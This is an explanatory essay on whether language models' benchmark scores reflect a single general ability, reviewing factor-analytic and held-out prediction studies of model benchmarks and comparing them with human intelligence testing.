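A benchmark can serve as a proxy for broad ability only if scores agree across tests that have little in common, such as tests of arithmetic, law and programming. Models that rank high on ARC-AGI-2 usually rank high on ARC-AGI-3 too, but one would expect that because the same designer made both tests. Researchers can now check for agreement across less similar tests, because hundreds of language models have scores on the same benchmarks.

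### Correlations and factors

Suppose that four models take three tests and get these scores out of 100:

| Model | Arithmetic | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The scores roughly rise together. A scores lowest on every test and D scores highest, though the order of B and C depends on the test.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise together. The average is 50 in both arithmetic and reading. A is 30 points below average in arithmetic and 20 below in reading, and the product of these differences is 600. The products for B, C and D are 0, −100 and 900, so the total is 1,400. C's product is negative because C is above average on one test and below average on the other. The squared differences from the average add up to 2,000 for arithmetic and 1,400 for reading. We divide the total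 by √(2,000 × 1,400) so that the units cancel out, which gives a correlation of about 0.84. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Programming correlates with arithmetic at 0.84 and with reading at 0.86.

Factor analysis tries to explain a table of correlations with a small number of unseen quantities, called factors. With one factor, it assumes that each score has the form

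z = λF + e

Here z is how far the model is above or below average on the test, F is the model's level on the factor, and e is what is specific to that model on that test. The loading λ is how strongly the test depends on the factor. If the e terms are unrelated to each other and to F, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the example, loadings of 0.90 for arithmetic and 0.93 for the other two tests reproduce all three correlations, since 0.90 × 0.93 is 0.84 and 0.93 × 0.93 is 0.86. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor accounts for, which averages about 84% here.

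This does not show that F exists, because three tests have three correlations and three loadings, so one factor will fit almost any set of positive correlations. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only twelve loadings on a single factor, so one factor can fit badly and the analyst may need several.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single ability that all the tests draw on to some degree. The correlations have replicated well. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. Other researchers have found similar factors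 in dogs, orangutans and deer.

If all tests draw mainly on one general factor, it hardly matters which one we use as a proxy, as long as it has a high loading on that factor. Spearman later called this "the indifference of the indicator". A law firm could then choose between two AI models by their mathematics scores. The mathematics questions wouldn't need to resemble legal work or be a representative sample of anything, which would answer much of Raji and colleagues' objection to general benchmarks.

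### One factor, three or eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than in people. They settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

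The factors were only partly related. Reasoning correlated with comprehension at 0.51 but with language modelling at only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. A developer could therefore improve a model on one kind of test while making it worse on another, which shouldn't happen if the tests all measured a single ability.

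Twenty-nine models are very few for this method, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second statistical method gave much the same factors, but it used the same models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored more than 3 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. Based on the published scores, these two models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in that factor, so it may mostly describe what was special about them.

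Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They settled on a structure with a general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading combined. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, as psychologists find in people, but that structure didn't fit the data, and a general factor alone didn't fit well either.

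The correlations may be higher than in people partly because the tests were longer. A person gets tired after a few dozen questions, while a model can answer thousands, so luck affects its score less. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than the ones psychologists use. All were in text, most came from a single benchmark, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. But people's scores on purely verbal tests still correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

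Scores also rise together among newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. If the factor fully explains why scores rise together, any two of the benchmarks should have a correlation of at least about 0.58.

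Haznitrama and colleagues regard the overlap between current benchmarks as a fault, because many of them measure the same thing, but a proxy depends on that overlap. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks at 0.86. But the picture version of one test, in which the model completes a grid of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With only ten models, the true correlation could be much higher, but the result is a reason not to assume that any sensible test would work as a proxy.

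In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike sometimes depended on different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA, which has hard science questions, depended on graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA depended on long-document comprehension.

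The number of factors depends heavily on the analyst's rules, so the disagreement between one factor and eight is smaller than it looks. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than those that appear in random data. Maimon and colleagues kept any factor that explained more variance than an average task, which is about 2.3% with 44 tasks, and aimed to explain at least 85% in total. Random numbers for 60 models and 44 tasks would typically contain more than a dozen factors above that 2.3% threshold.

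Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. Under that assumption, a general ability can't appear as one factor underlying the others, so its effects are divided among the eight. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

The choice of tests matters too. The *ADELE technical blog*, on methods for evaluating AI, notes that psychologists needed decades to build tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set. Until that set exists, a single factor in benchmark scores may partly reflect which tests people like to build.

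### A single scale for models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has built a single scale on the assumption that one dimension is enough. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts the model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher. Epoch AI fits every capability, difficulty and slope at once, using all the scores it has. Two models released years apart may never have been tested on the same benchmark, but the index can still compare them through models released in between that were tested on both models' benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

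Epoch AI compared benchmarks directly and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, correlated at 0.79, and those in different categories at 0.68. (Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures at one point, but the rest of the text makes clear which is which.) The small gap supports the idea of a general factor, since a coding test was almost as good a guide to mathematics as to another coding test.

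The general dimension doesn't explain all the differences between models' scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest dimension in its data accounted for about half the variance. The next largest was barely distinguishable from noise, but models high on it were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks, and relatively bad at video and very hard mathematics. The author called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

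Epoch AI's figure of half is well below the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's benchmarks were more varied and it filled many gaps in its table with estimates from similar models. Still, it's plausible that a general factor accounts for less when the tests include video and computer use as well as written questions.

### What a correlation buys

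*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports the highest average correlation in recent work, 0.79 among the twelve benchmarks of a commercial leaderboard. The square of a correlation is the share of variance in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62% of the variance and still leaves about 38% unexplained.

A buyer may find it more useful to know how often two tests rank a pair of models in the same order. If scores follow a bell curve, the probability that the tests agree is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between their scores. Chance alone would give 50%.

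| Source of the correlation | Average correlation | Variance left unexplained | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, upper estimate | 0.50 | 75% | 67% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 0.56 | 69% | 69% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 0.73 | 47% | 76% |
| Zhu | 0.79 | 38% | 79% |

Even with a correlation of 0.79 between two tests, a buyer who chose the model with the better score on one would choose the model with the worse score on the other about one time in five. Many of those mistakes would be between nearly equal models, so the buyer would lose little performance.

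Combining tests improves predictions of an unmeasured one, but only up to a point. Suppose that a single factor explains everything the tests share and that any two of them correlate at 0.79. Each test then has a loading of √0.79, or about 0.89, on the factor. Knowing a model's score on one test would leave 38% of the variance on another unexplained, and knowing its exact level on the factor would still leave 21%. An index of many benchmarks can approach 21% but can't go below it without information about the particular skill.

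These figures are for an average pair of tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, two tests of elementary mathematics correlated at only 0.35. A buyer usually doesn't know whether the correlation between a benchmark and the job they need done is closer to the average or to 0.35.

### Size and release date

The main objection to a general factor in AI is that something else could make benchmark scores rise together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, and so do newer ones. The general factor could be little more than a measure of how large or recent a model is.

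There is good evidence that larger models tend to do better across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general factor score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values it learns during training. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues also found that larger models did better on all three of their factors, especially comprehension.

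Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, then kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A small model that beat its prediction would then rank above a large one that only matched its own. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

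By the formula above, a correlation of 0.48 would put about 66% of pairs in the same order, compared with 72% at 0.64. Much of the agreement therefore remains among models of the same size. Psychologists find a correlation of about 0.48 in people. The largest dimension in the data also shrank by only about a fifth.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion produced by size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the model Kearns prefers, which includes size, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36% instead. But this model also converts the scores to a different scale, to allow for guessing and for scores levelling off near 100%. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the largest factors had almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. The change of scale seems to have split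 the general factor, so this comparison is not good evidence that size created it.

The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train a model of a given size on more or less text. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates each model family's strengths on different benchmarks after adjusting for both model size and the amount of training text. Some of these strengths still correlated. For example, families that were unusually good at BIG-Bench Hard tended to be unusually good at mathematics, with a correlation above 0.5.

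For the newest models, release date is often a better control than the number of parameters, which companies rarely publish. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will correlate with almost anything, because models that far apart rank the same way on nearly every test. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor.

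How much this matters depends on who is using the proxy. Adjusting children's reading scores for age doesn't change the fact that older children read better. Likewise, if a larger model is better at both law and mathematics, its mathematics score is a good sign that it is better at law, whatever the reason. Someone comparing this year's models with those of three years ago can rely on the full correlation. But a buyer usually chooses between models of about the same date and size, so the lower figure is more relevant. Among models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores, for example, that test was a poor guide to how they ranked on ARC-AGI-3.

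The large numbers of models in these studies can also make the results look more precise than they are. Many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models, and copies tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from stricter and looser ways of removing copies, which suggests the choice of method mattered little, but Kearns kept nearly every model on the leaderboard.

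### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac chose not to call their factor intelligence. Psychologists distinguish intelligence, which involves solving new problems, from achievement, which is what a person has already learned. Chollet similarly separates skill from the ability to learn. A student can get good marks in history, biology and law through either intelligence or achievement.

Developers train language models on a very large part of the written record, which covers nearly every subject. A model with more training, or more capacity to learn from it, would do better on tests of many subjects even if it were no better at new problems. Ilić and Gignac note that developers are supposed to keep benchmark questions out of the training data, which gives some reason to call success on those questions intelligence. They also note that models often fail to apply what they have learned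 to unfamiliar cases, and they leave open whether the success should be called intelligence.

We can't tell from the correlations whether a general ability produces them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued in 1916 that a general factor could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and every test draws on 50 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis will find a strong general factor, although no single ability affects all the tests.

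Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for AI. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay for all the work. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds.

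The two worlds would differ on tasks that no developer had worked on. In the deep world, a model's benchmark scores would still predict its performance on such a task well, while in the contingent world they might be almost useless. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on computer work and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

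The same uncertainty exists with people, since coaching can raise test scores, but to a lesser degree because no one can study for every mental test at once. An AI company can come fairly close to preparing a model for every test, so a general factor in models is weaker evidence of a general ability than it would be in people.

### Levels and missing abilities

Correlations also don't measure how good any model is. If the programming test in the first table were ten times harder, and the models scored 1, 5, 4 and 6 instead of 10, 50, 40 and 60, every correlation would stay the same. D would still score highest, but it would get almost everything wrong. Epoch AI's index has the same limitation, and Epoch AI says its values mean nothing on their own. To interpret a score of 150, someone has to look up what models at that level score on a particular benchmark. A buyer who needs a model that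 gets contracts right 99% of the time can't learn from a ranking whether such a model exists.

Correlations also cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks. If all four models scored zero on a fourth test, its scores would not vary, so calculating their correlation with the other scores would require dividing by zero. An analyst would have to leave the test out, and the general factor would look just as strong without it. This nearly happened when ARC-AGI-3 came out and the leading models all scored below 1%.

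## Predicting scores on tests not taken

The most direct way to check a proxy is to use it to predict systems' scores on another test and measure the error. Researchers can do this with existing scores by hiding one benchmark's results and predicting them from scores on the other benchmarks. Statisticians call this held-out prediction.

Predicting unseen scores is a stricter check than factor analysis, which describes scores the analyst has already seen. With enough factors, the analysis can describe any table of scores almost perfectly, including patterns that arose by chance. Those patterns don't recur in new scores, so predictions that rely on them fail.

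### Keeping the answers out

Suppose we have a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and we want to know how well the other benchmarks predict scores on a law test. We set the law column aside and divide the models into five groups. From four of the groups, we work out a formula that turns a model's other scores into its law score. We then apply the formula to the fifth group, whose law scores we haven't used, and record the errors. We repeat this until every group has had a turn. The usual summary is

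R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the real scores)

An R² of 1 means every prediction was exactly right, and an R² of 0 means the predictions were only as accurate as guessing the average law score for every model.

The hidden scores can easily leak into the prediction. If we summarise each model by its average on twelve unrelated benchmarks, that average will account for about 8% of the variance in each benchmark, because each benchmark makes up a twelfth of the average. With four benchmarks, the figure would be 25%. A factor can leak in the same way because it is a weighted sum of scores. Filling in a missing score can also cause a leak if the estimate draws on models from the fifth group. So we have to leave the law column out of the factors and redo every other step using only the other four groups.

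We still learned the formula from other models' law scores, so it works only for a new model on a test that others have taken. A firm with a task no model has tried would have no scores to fit a formula to. To imitate that firm's position, a researcher has to hide every model's scores on the task.

### Twelve benchmarks from one leaderboard

Zhu ran a test of this kind on scores captured from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

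Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", are meant to stand for paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and in the other two the model serves simulated customers under a company's rules. The remaining eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific and terminal coding, long documents and following instructions.

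Zhu fixed four hypotheses before the analysis, each with a threshold:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance the benchmarks share | 74.5%: met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, and a share at least 15 points lower after adjusting for date | R² of 0.505: met. Drop of 14.9 points: missed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor after adjusting for date | Only one factor found: not met |
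| Several factors predict hidden economic scores better than an average | A clear gain overall, and on most of the four | Clear gain, on three of four: met, with some methods |

Zhu counted the drop of 14.9 points as a failure, though it is statistically indistinguishable from a drop of 15. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

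For the fourth hypothesis, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu measured the typical error in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Predictor | Variance explained in hidden economic scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 77% | 0.47 |
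| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |

The simple average did very well, explaining 77% of the variance, but its typical error is still nearly half of what it would be with no information. Release date and scale also explain much of the variance, so part of the average's success comes from tracking how new a model is.

A single general factor could produce the same 77%. If one factor explained everything the benchmarks share, and every pair correlated at 0.79, the mean correlation on this leaderboard, then the average of eleven scores should explain 0.79² × 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.79) = 77% of the variance in the twelfth. The exact match is partly luck, since the real correlations vary, but it suggests that the average score predicted economic scores about as well as it would have predicted scores on any other benchmark.

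Zhu also tried the first of the three factors on its own, and it explained only 11%. This low figure probably results from how Zhu calculated the factor scores for prediction, rather than from the lack of a dominant general factor. The three factors are strongly correlated, and the formula removes most of what each has in common with the other two, so what remained of the first factor was a poor measure of general ability.

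### Why the two kinds of test disagree

By the third hypothesis's test, the economic benchmarks don't differ notably from the others and one factor is enough, but by the fourth's, one number is not enough. Zhu argues that neither test is flawed and that the results differ partly because the tests require different amounts of evidence.

Zhu counted only factors larger than those in random data of the same size. The first factor accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks. The second accounted for as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, well below the threshold of 1.57. With only 96 configurations, even random data contain fairly large factors, so this test would miss a real but small second ability.

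A small gain in prediction is easier to detect when both predictions are made for the same configurations, as in Zhu's comparison, because whatever makes a configuration hard to predict mostly affects both and cancels out. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055.

The two tests also have different purposes, since the first checks whether economic benchmarks form a group of their own and the second checks whether a single number leaves anything out. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average, so whatever the average leaves out isn't specific to paid work. An overall average can therefore lose useful information even if GDPval measures no separate ability.

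Whether three factors predict better than the average depends on the method. They did better with two linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum. They did worse on all four economic benchmarks with two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predict each group's mean score. There, squared error rose by about 0.2, several times the linear methods' gain. The tree-based methods were also less accurate than the linear ones with the average alone, and 96 configurations are probably too few for them to learn how three numbers add up, so it is reasonable to give the linear result more weight. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so the fourth hypothesis passed partly because of which method was chosen later.

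The most important limitation is that when Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu therefore predicted one customer-service test partly from another in the same family, and Terminal-Bench partly from a harder version of that benchmark. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test. The study also had no outside measure of work, such as whether a client accepted what a model produced, so it shows only that benchmarks predict other benchmarks.

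The evidence that the hypotheses came before the data is decent but not conclusive. According to Zhu's files, the plan was saved 59 minutes before the data were captured, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards. The results also cover only one leaderboard on one day, and only models that their makers had submitted.

### Stronger models and hidden puzzles

Zhu predicted scores for models much like those used to fit the formula. Predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker ones is harder. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, at a time when it was unclear whether models trained on text and code would make good agents, meaning systems that carry out a task over many steps.

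"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reduced each model's scores on simple benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and short programs to three numbers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that turned a weighted sum of those numbers into a score on a collection of agent tasks. The curve was fitted to weaker models, and its predictions for the strongest models were close to their actual scores. Programming scores had a large weight in the predictions, which makes sense because agents often work by writing code.

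The agent result rests on only three predictions about two models. Ruan and colleagues held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks, and only GPT-4 on another. They had better evidence for simpler tasks, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. They published their formulas in May 2024, and four months later the predictions held up on 20 newer models, including one much larger than most of those they had used. This is stronger evidence than predicting hidden scores that the researchers already had, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

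Kearns tested a similar method on far more models, using their BIG-Bench Hard scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores to learn how those abilities related to the hidden task, and predicted the highest 20%. The table shows the average squared error on a transformed scale, where lower errors are better.

| Predictor | Average squared error |
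|---|---|
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.473 |
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |

Both methods that used other scores predicted much better than size alone. Kearns's model allows for quirks of individual tasks, such as odd wording, so that they don't distort the estimates of ability. This may help, but the results don't show that it does. Kearns's model was better than the other method on 12 of the 19 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, it would do better on at least 12 tasks about 18% of the time. About 70% of its average advantage comes from one task about putting events in time order. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant.

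The choice of hidden task mattered much more than the choice of method. Compared with using size alone, Kearns's model reduced the error by 93% for questions about a table of penguins, but by only 16% for counting objects. Both tasks are short multiple-choice puzzles from the same benchmark, so someone choosing a proxy might not have guessed that one would be so much easier to predict. If predictions vary this much within one benchmark, a good average result is weak evidence that the prediction for a particular new task will be accurate.

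### Tests written for one occupation

A firm might expect a test of legal questions to predict a model's performance on legal work better than a general test would. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* by writing separate tests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and comparing the results with GDPval's own scores.

Wan and colleagues generated the questions with a language model that played a worker in each occupation. A simulated interviewer asked the worker for a request to a chatbot that had saved nearly all the time on some task. A second model checked that someone in that job would plausibly make the request and that it included enough information to answer. If it failed either check, the interviewer asked for a request that had saved less time. Another model then judged the tested models' answers against those of a reference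 model. Fifty questions for each occupation cost less than $1,000 in total, while they estimate, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval's questions cost over $500,000.

Across ten models, the rank correlation between an occupational test and GDPval's scores for the same occupation averaged 0.67. The occupational tests matched or beat general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, though only seven of nine were statistically significant. This is modest support for using tests that resemble the job. With ten models, a single correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and averaging over occupations doesn't narrow it much because the same ten models appear in every one.

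It is also unclear how much matching the test to the occupation improves prediction. Wan and colleagues wrote other tests for specific work activities from real users' questions, and these mostly ranked the models in a similar order. The same model won 35 of the 37 tests that had a clear winner. If the occupation matters, legal questions should predict legal work better than nursing questions do. Without evidence of this, the occupational tests may just be good general tests of how well a chatbot answers requests from people at work.

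### Predicting individual answers

A firm may also want to know which jobs a model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, based on what the question demands.

Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales that start at 0, for no demand, and currently end at "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, since it is harder to get ten easy sums all right than to get one right. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and several similar statements might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding minds. A language model does the rating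 from written instructions, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. They add a nineteenth rating for how hard the answer is to guess.

A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. These abilities form a profile that one can compare with a question's demands. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this approach, in which researchers choose the abilities in advance, with factor analysis, which extracts them from the scores.

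To test the predictions, Zhou and colleagues gave 15 models 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a program that uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program estimates a higher chance of success for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. They compared this method with two others that used the question's text, one based on its words and one a language model trained to make the predictions.

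| What the predictor had not seen | Ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted scores no better than a language model given only the questions, but they did better on new tasks. The predictor based on words did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, so it had probably learned which words went with easy or hard questions in the old benchmarks.

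The ratings were less useful for the models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the strong models' abilities. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so the same questions would presumably be even less useful for predicting where the newest ones fail.

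Using a model's average accuracy to predict its success on each question gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the prediction is the same for every question. This makes it a weak baseline, and a single rating of each question's overall difficulty would be a fairer one. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their ratings predicted success nearly as well as all 19. Their results therefore support rating questions by what they demand, but don't show that a model has 18 separate abilities.

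### One score, an average or a profile

On Zhu's leaderboard, a typical benchmark explains about 62% of the variance in another, while an average of eleven explains 77% and three factors explain 81%. Most of the improvement comes from averaging. An average is also less sensitive to a fault in one test. If training on one benchmark raises a model's score on it by 11 points, a prediction from that score alone will be badly inflated, but the average of eleven will rise by only one point.

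An average is a reasonable way for a law firm to choose between models, especially if their scores are far apart. But to decide which contracts a lawyer should check, the firm needs something like Zhou and colleagues' ratings, which could identify the contracts that demand more than the model can do. Even then, an AUROC of 0.75 means the ratings will put a randomly chosen success and failure in the wrong order a quarter of the time, so the firm would still have to check some of the contracts that looked easy.

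A profile can also miss abilities its designers left out. Zhou and colleagues' scales don't cover navigation, images or robotics, and few of their questions involve acting over many steps. A month-long project is hard to rate like a single question, because what it demands in the third week depends on what the model did in the first.

None of these predictors works well for an ability missing from every model used to fit them, as with ARC-AGI-3's games at launch. Developers can also know about a benchmark that was hidden from the analyst. By July 2026, AI companies knew about GDPval and Terminal-Bench and could have trained their models on similar work. Even perfect predictions of those scores therefore wouldn't settle Epoch AI's question of whether the scores come from one deep ability or from abilities that companies built separately.

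## Tests made for people and given to machines

Psychologists have far more experience with proxy tests than AI researchers do, but nearly all of it comes from testing people. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) notes that a person's score on a test of cognitive ability is the best single predictor of how well they will do at school and at work. That is a reason to try such tests on machines, but whether a machine's score means the same thing depends on why a short test works for people.

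There seem to be two main reasons why a short test can indicate a person's wider abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern described by Spearman's general factor. People also misunderstand things in a fairly small number of ways, so an examiner who knows the usual mistakes can check for them with a few questions. A machine may differ from people in either respect.

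### How well proxies work in people

Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants to measure how well chess skill indicates general ability in people. On average, chess skill correlated at 0.24 with tests of reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed, so these abilities account for about 6% of the variance in chess skill. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two chess players would also do better on the cognitive test only about 58% of the time. The correlation was highest for tests with numbers, at 0.35, and lowest for visual and spatial tests, at 0.13.

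The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution about this difference. Ranked players differ less in skill than chess players in general, which lowers any correlation. Age could also contribute, because all the adults were ranked while most of the children were not. For full IQ scores the average correlation was 0.10, which could be due to chance. It rose to 0.24 when one small group of elite young players was excluded, because players with higher IQs in that group tended to be weaker at chess.

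In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the players averaged 120.5, compared with 100 in the general population. An earlier review had concluded that chess attracts people of high ability. Someone who plays serious chess is therefore probably above average in intelligence, but perhaps mostly because of who takes up the game. Nothing similar determines which machines play chess, so this weak inference doesn't apply to Deep Blue.

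Practice can also make a human test less informative. People who retake the same cognitive test gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average, or 6 IQ points, according to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for generating test questions by computer. With a different version of the test, they gain about 3 points. If the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often nearly as large as for the identical test. Some of the gain lasts for years.

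*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible reasons people respond faster when they retake a test. Their ability may have increased, something irrelevant to the ability may have stopped interfering, or they may have learned tricks that work only on that test. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g*, te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007) looked for an increase in general ability, which psychologists call *g*. If practice raised *g*, people should gain most on the tests that depend on it most. The researchers found that practice raised scores without a matching rise in *g*.

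Statisticians have criticised this way of comparing gains with loadings, at least when it is applied to other questions, so the result doesn't prove that practice never improves general ability. But it fits the ordinary view that someone who does fifty practice papers gets better at that kind of paper. An examiner who doesn't know about the practice will overestimate what else the person can do.

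### A small program with an average IQ

The program by Sanghi and Dowe that scored near the human average was about 960 lines long. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type.

The program could reliably answer only two types of question. One was continuing a sequence, such as 7, 10, 13, 16, for which it tried constant differences, constant ratios, squares and a few other patterns. The other was finding letters that complete several words at once, such as "de" for "ma", "fa" and "chara", for which it searched a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe had to reformat most of the questions before entering them. When the program couldn't take a question at all, as with pictures,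 they gave it the average mark for a random guess.

Sanghi and Dowe's program averaged 96.27 across twelve tests. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck but 78 on the other four, scoring 59 and 60 on two of them. It did well on questions involving mathematics and patterns, and badly on those involving language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe remark that a score above 120 on one IQ test and below 50 on another would be abnormal. A person's scores normally vary less between tests, which is why one test is usually enough for a person.

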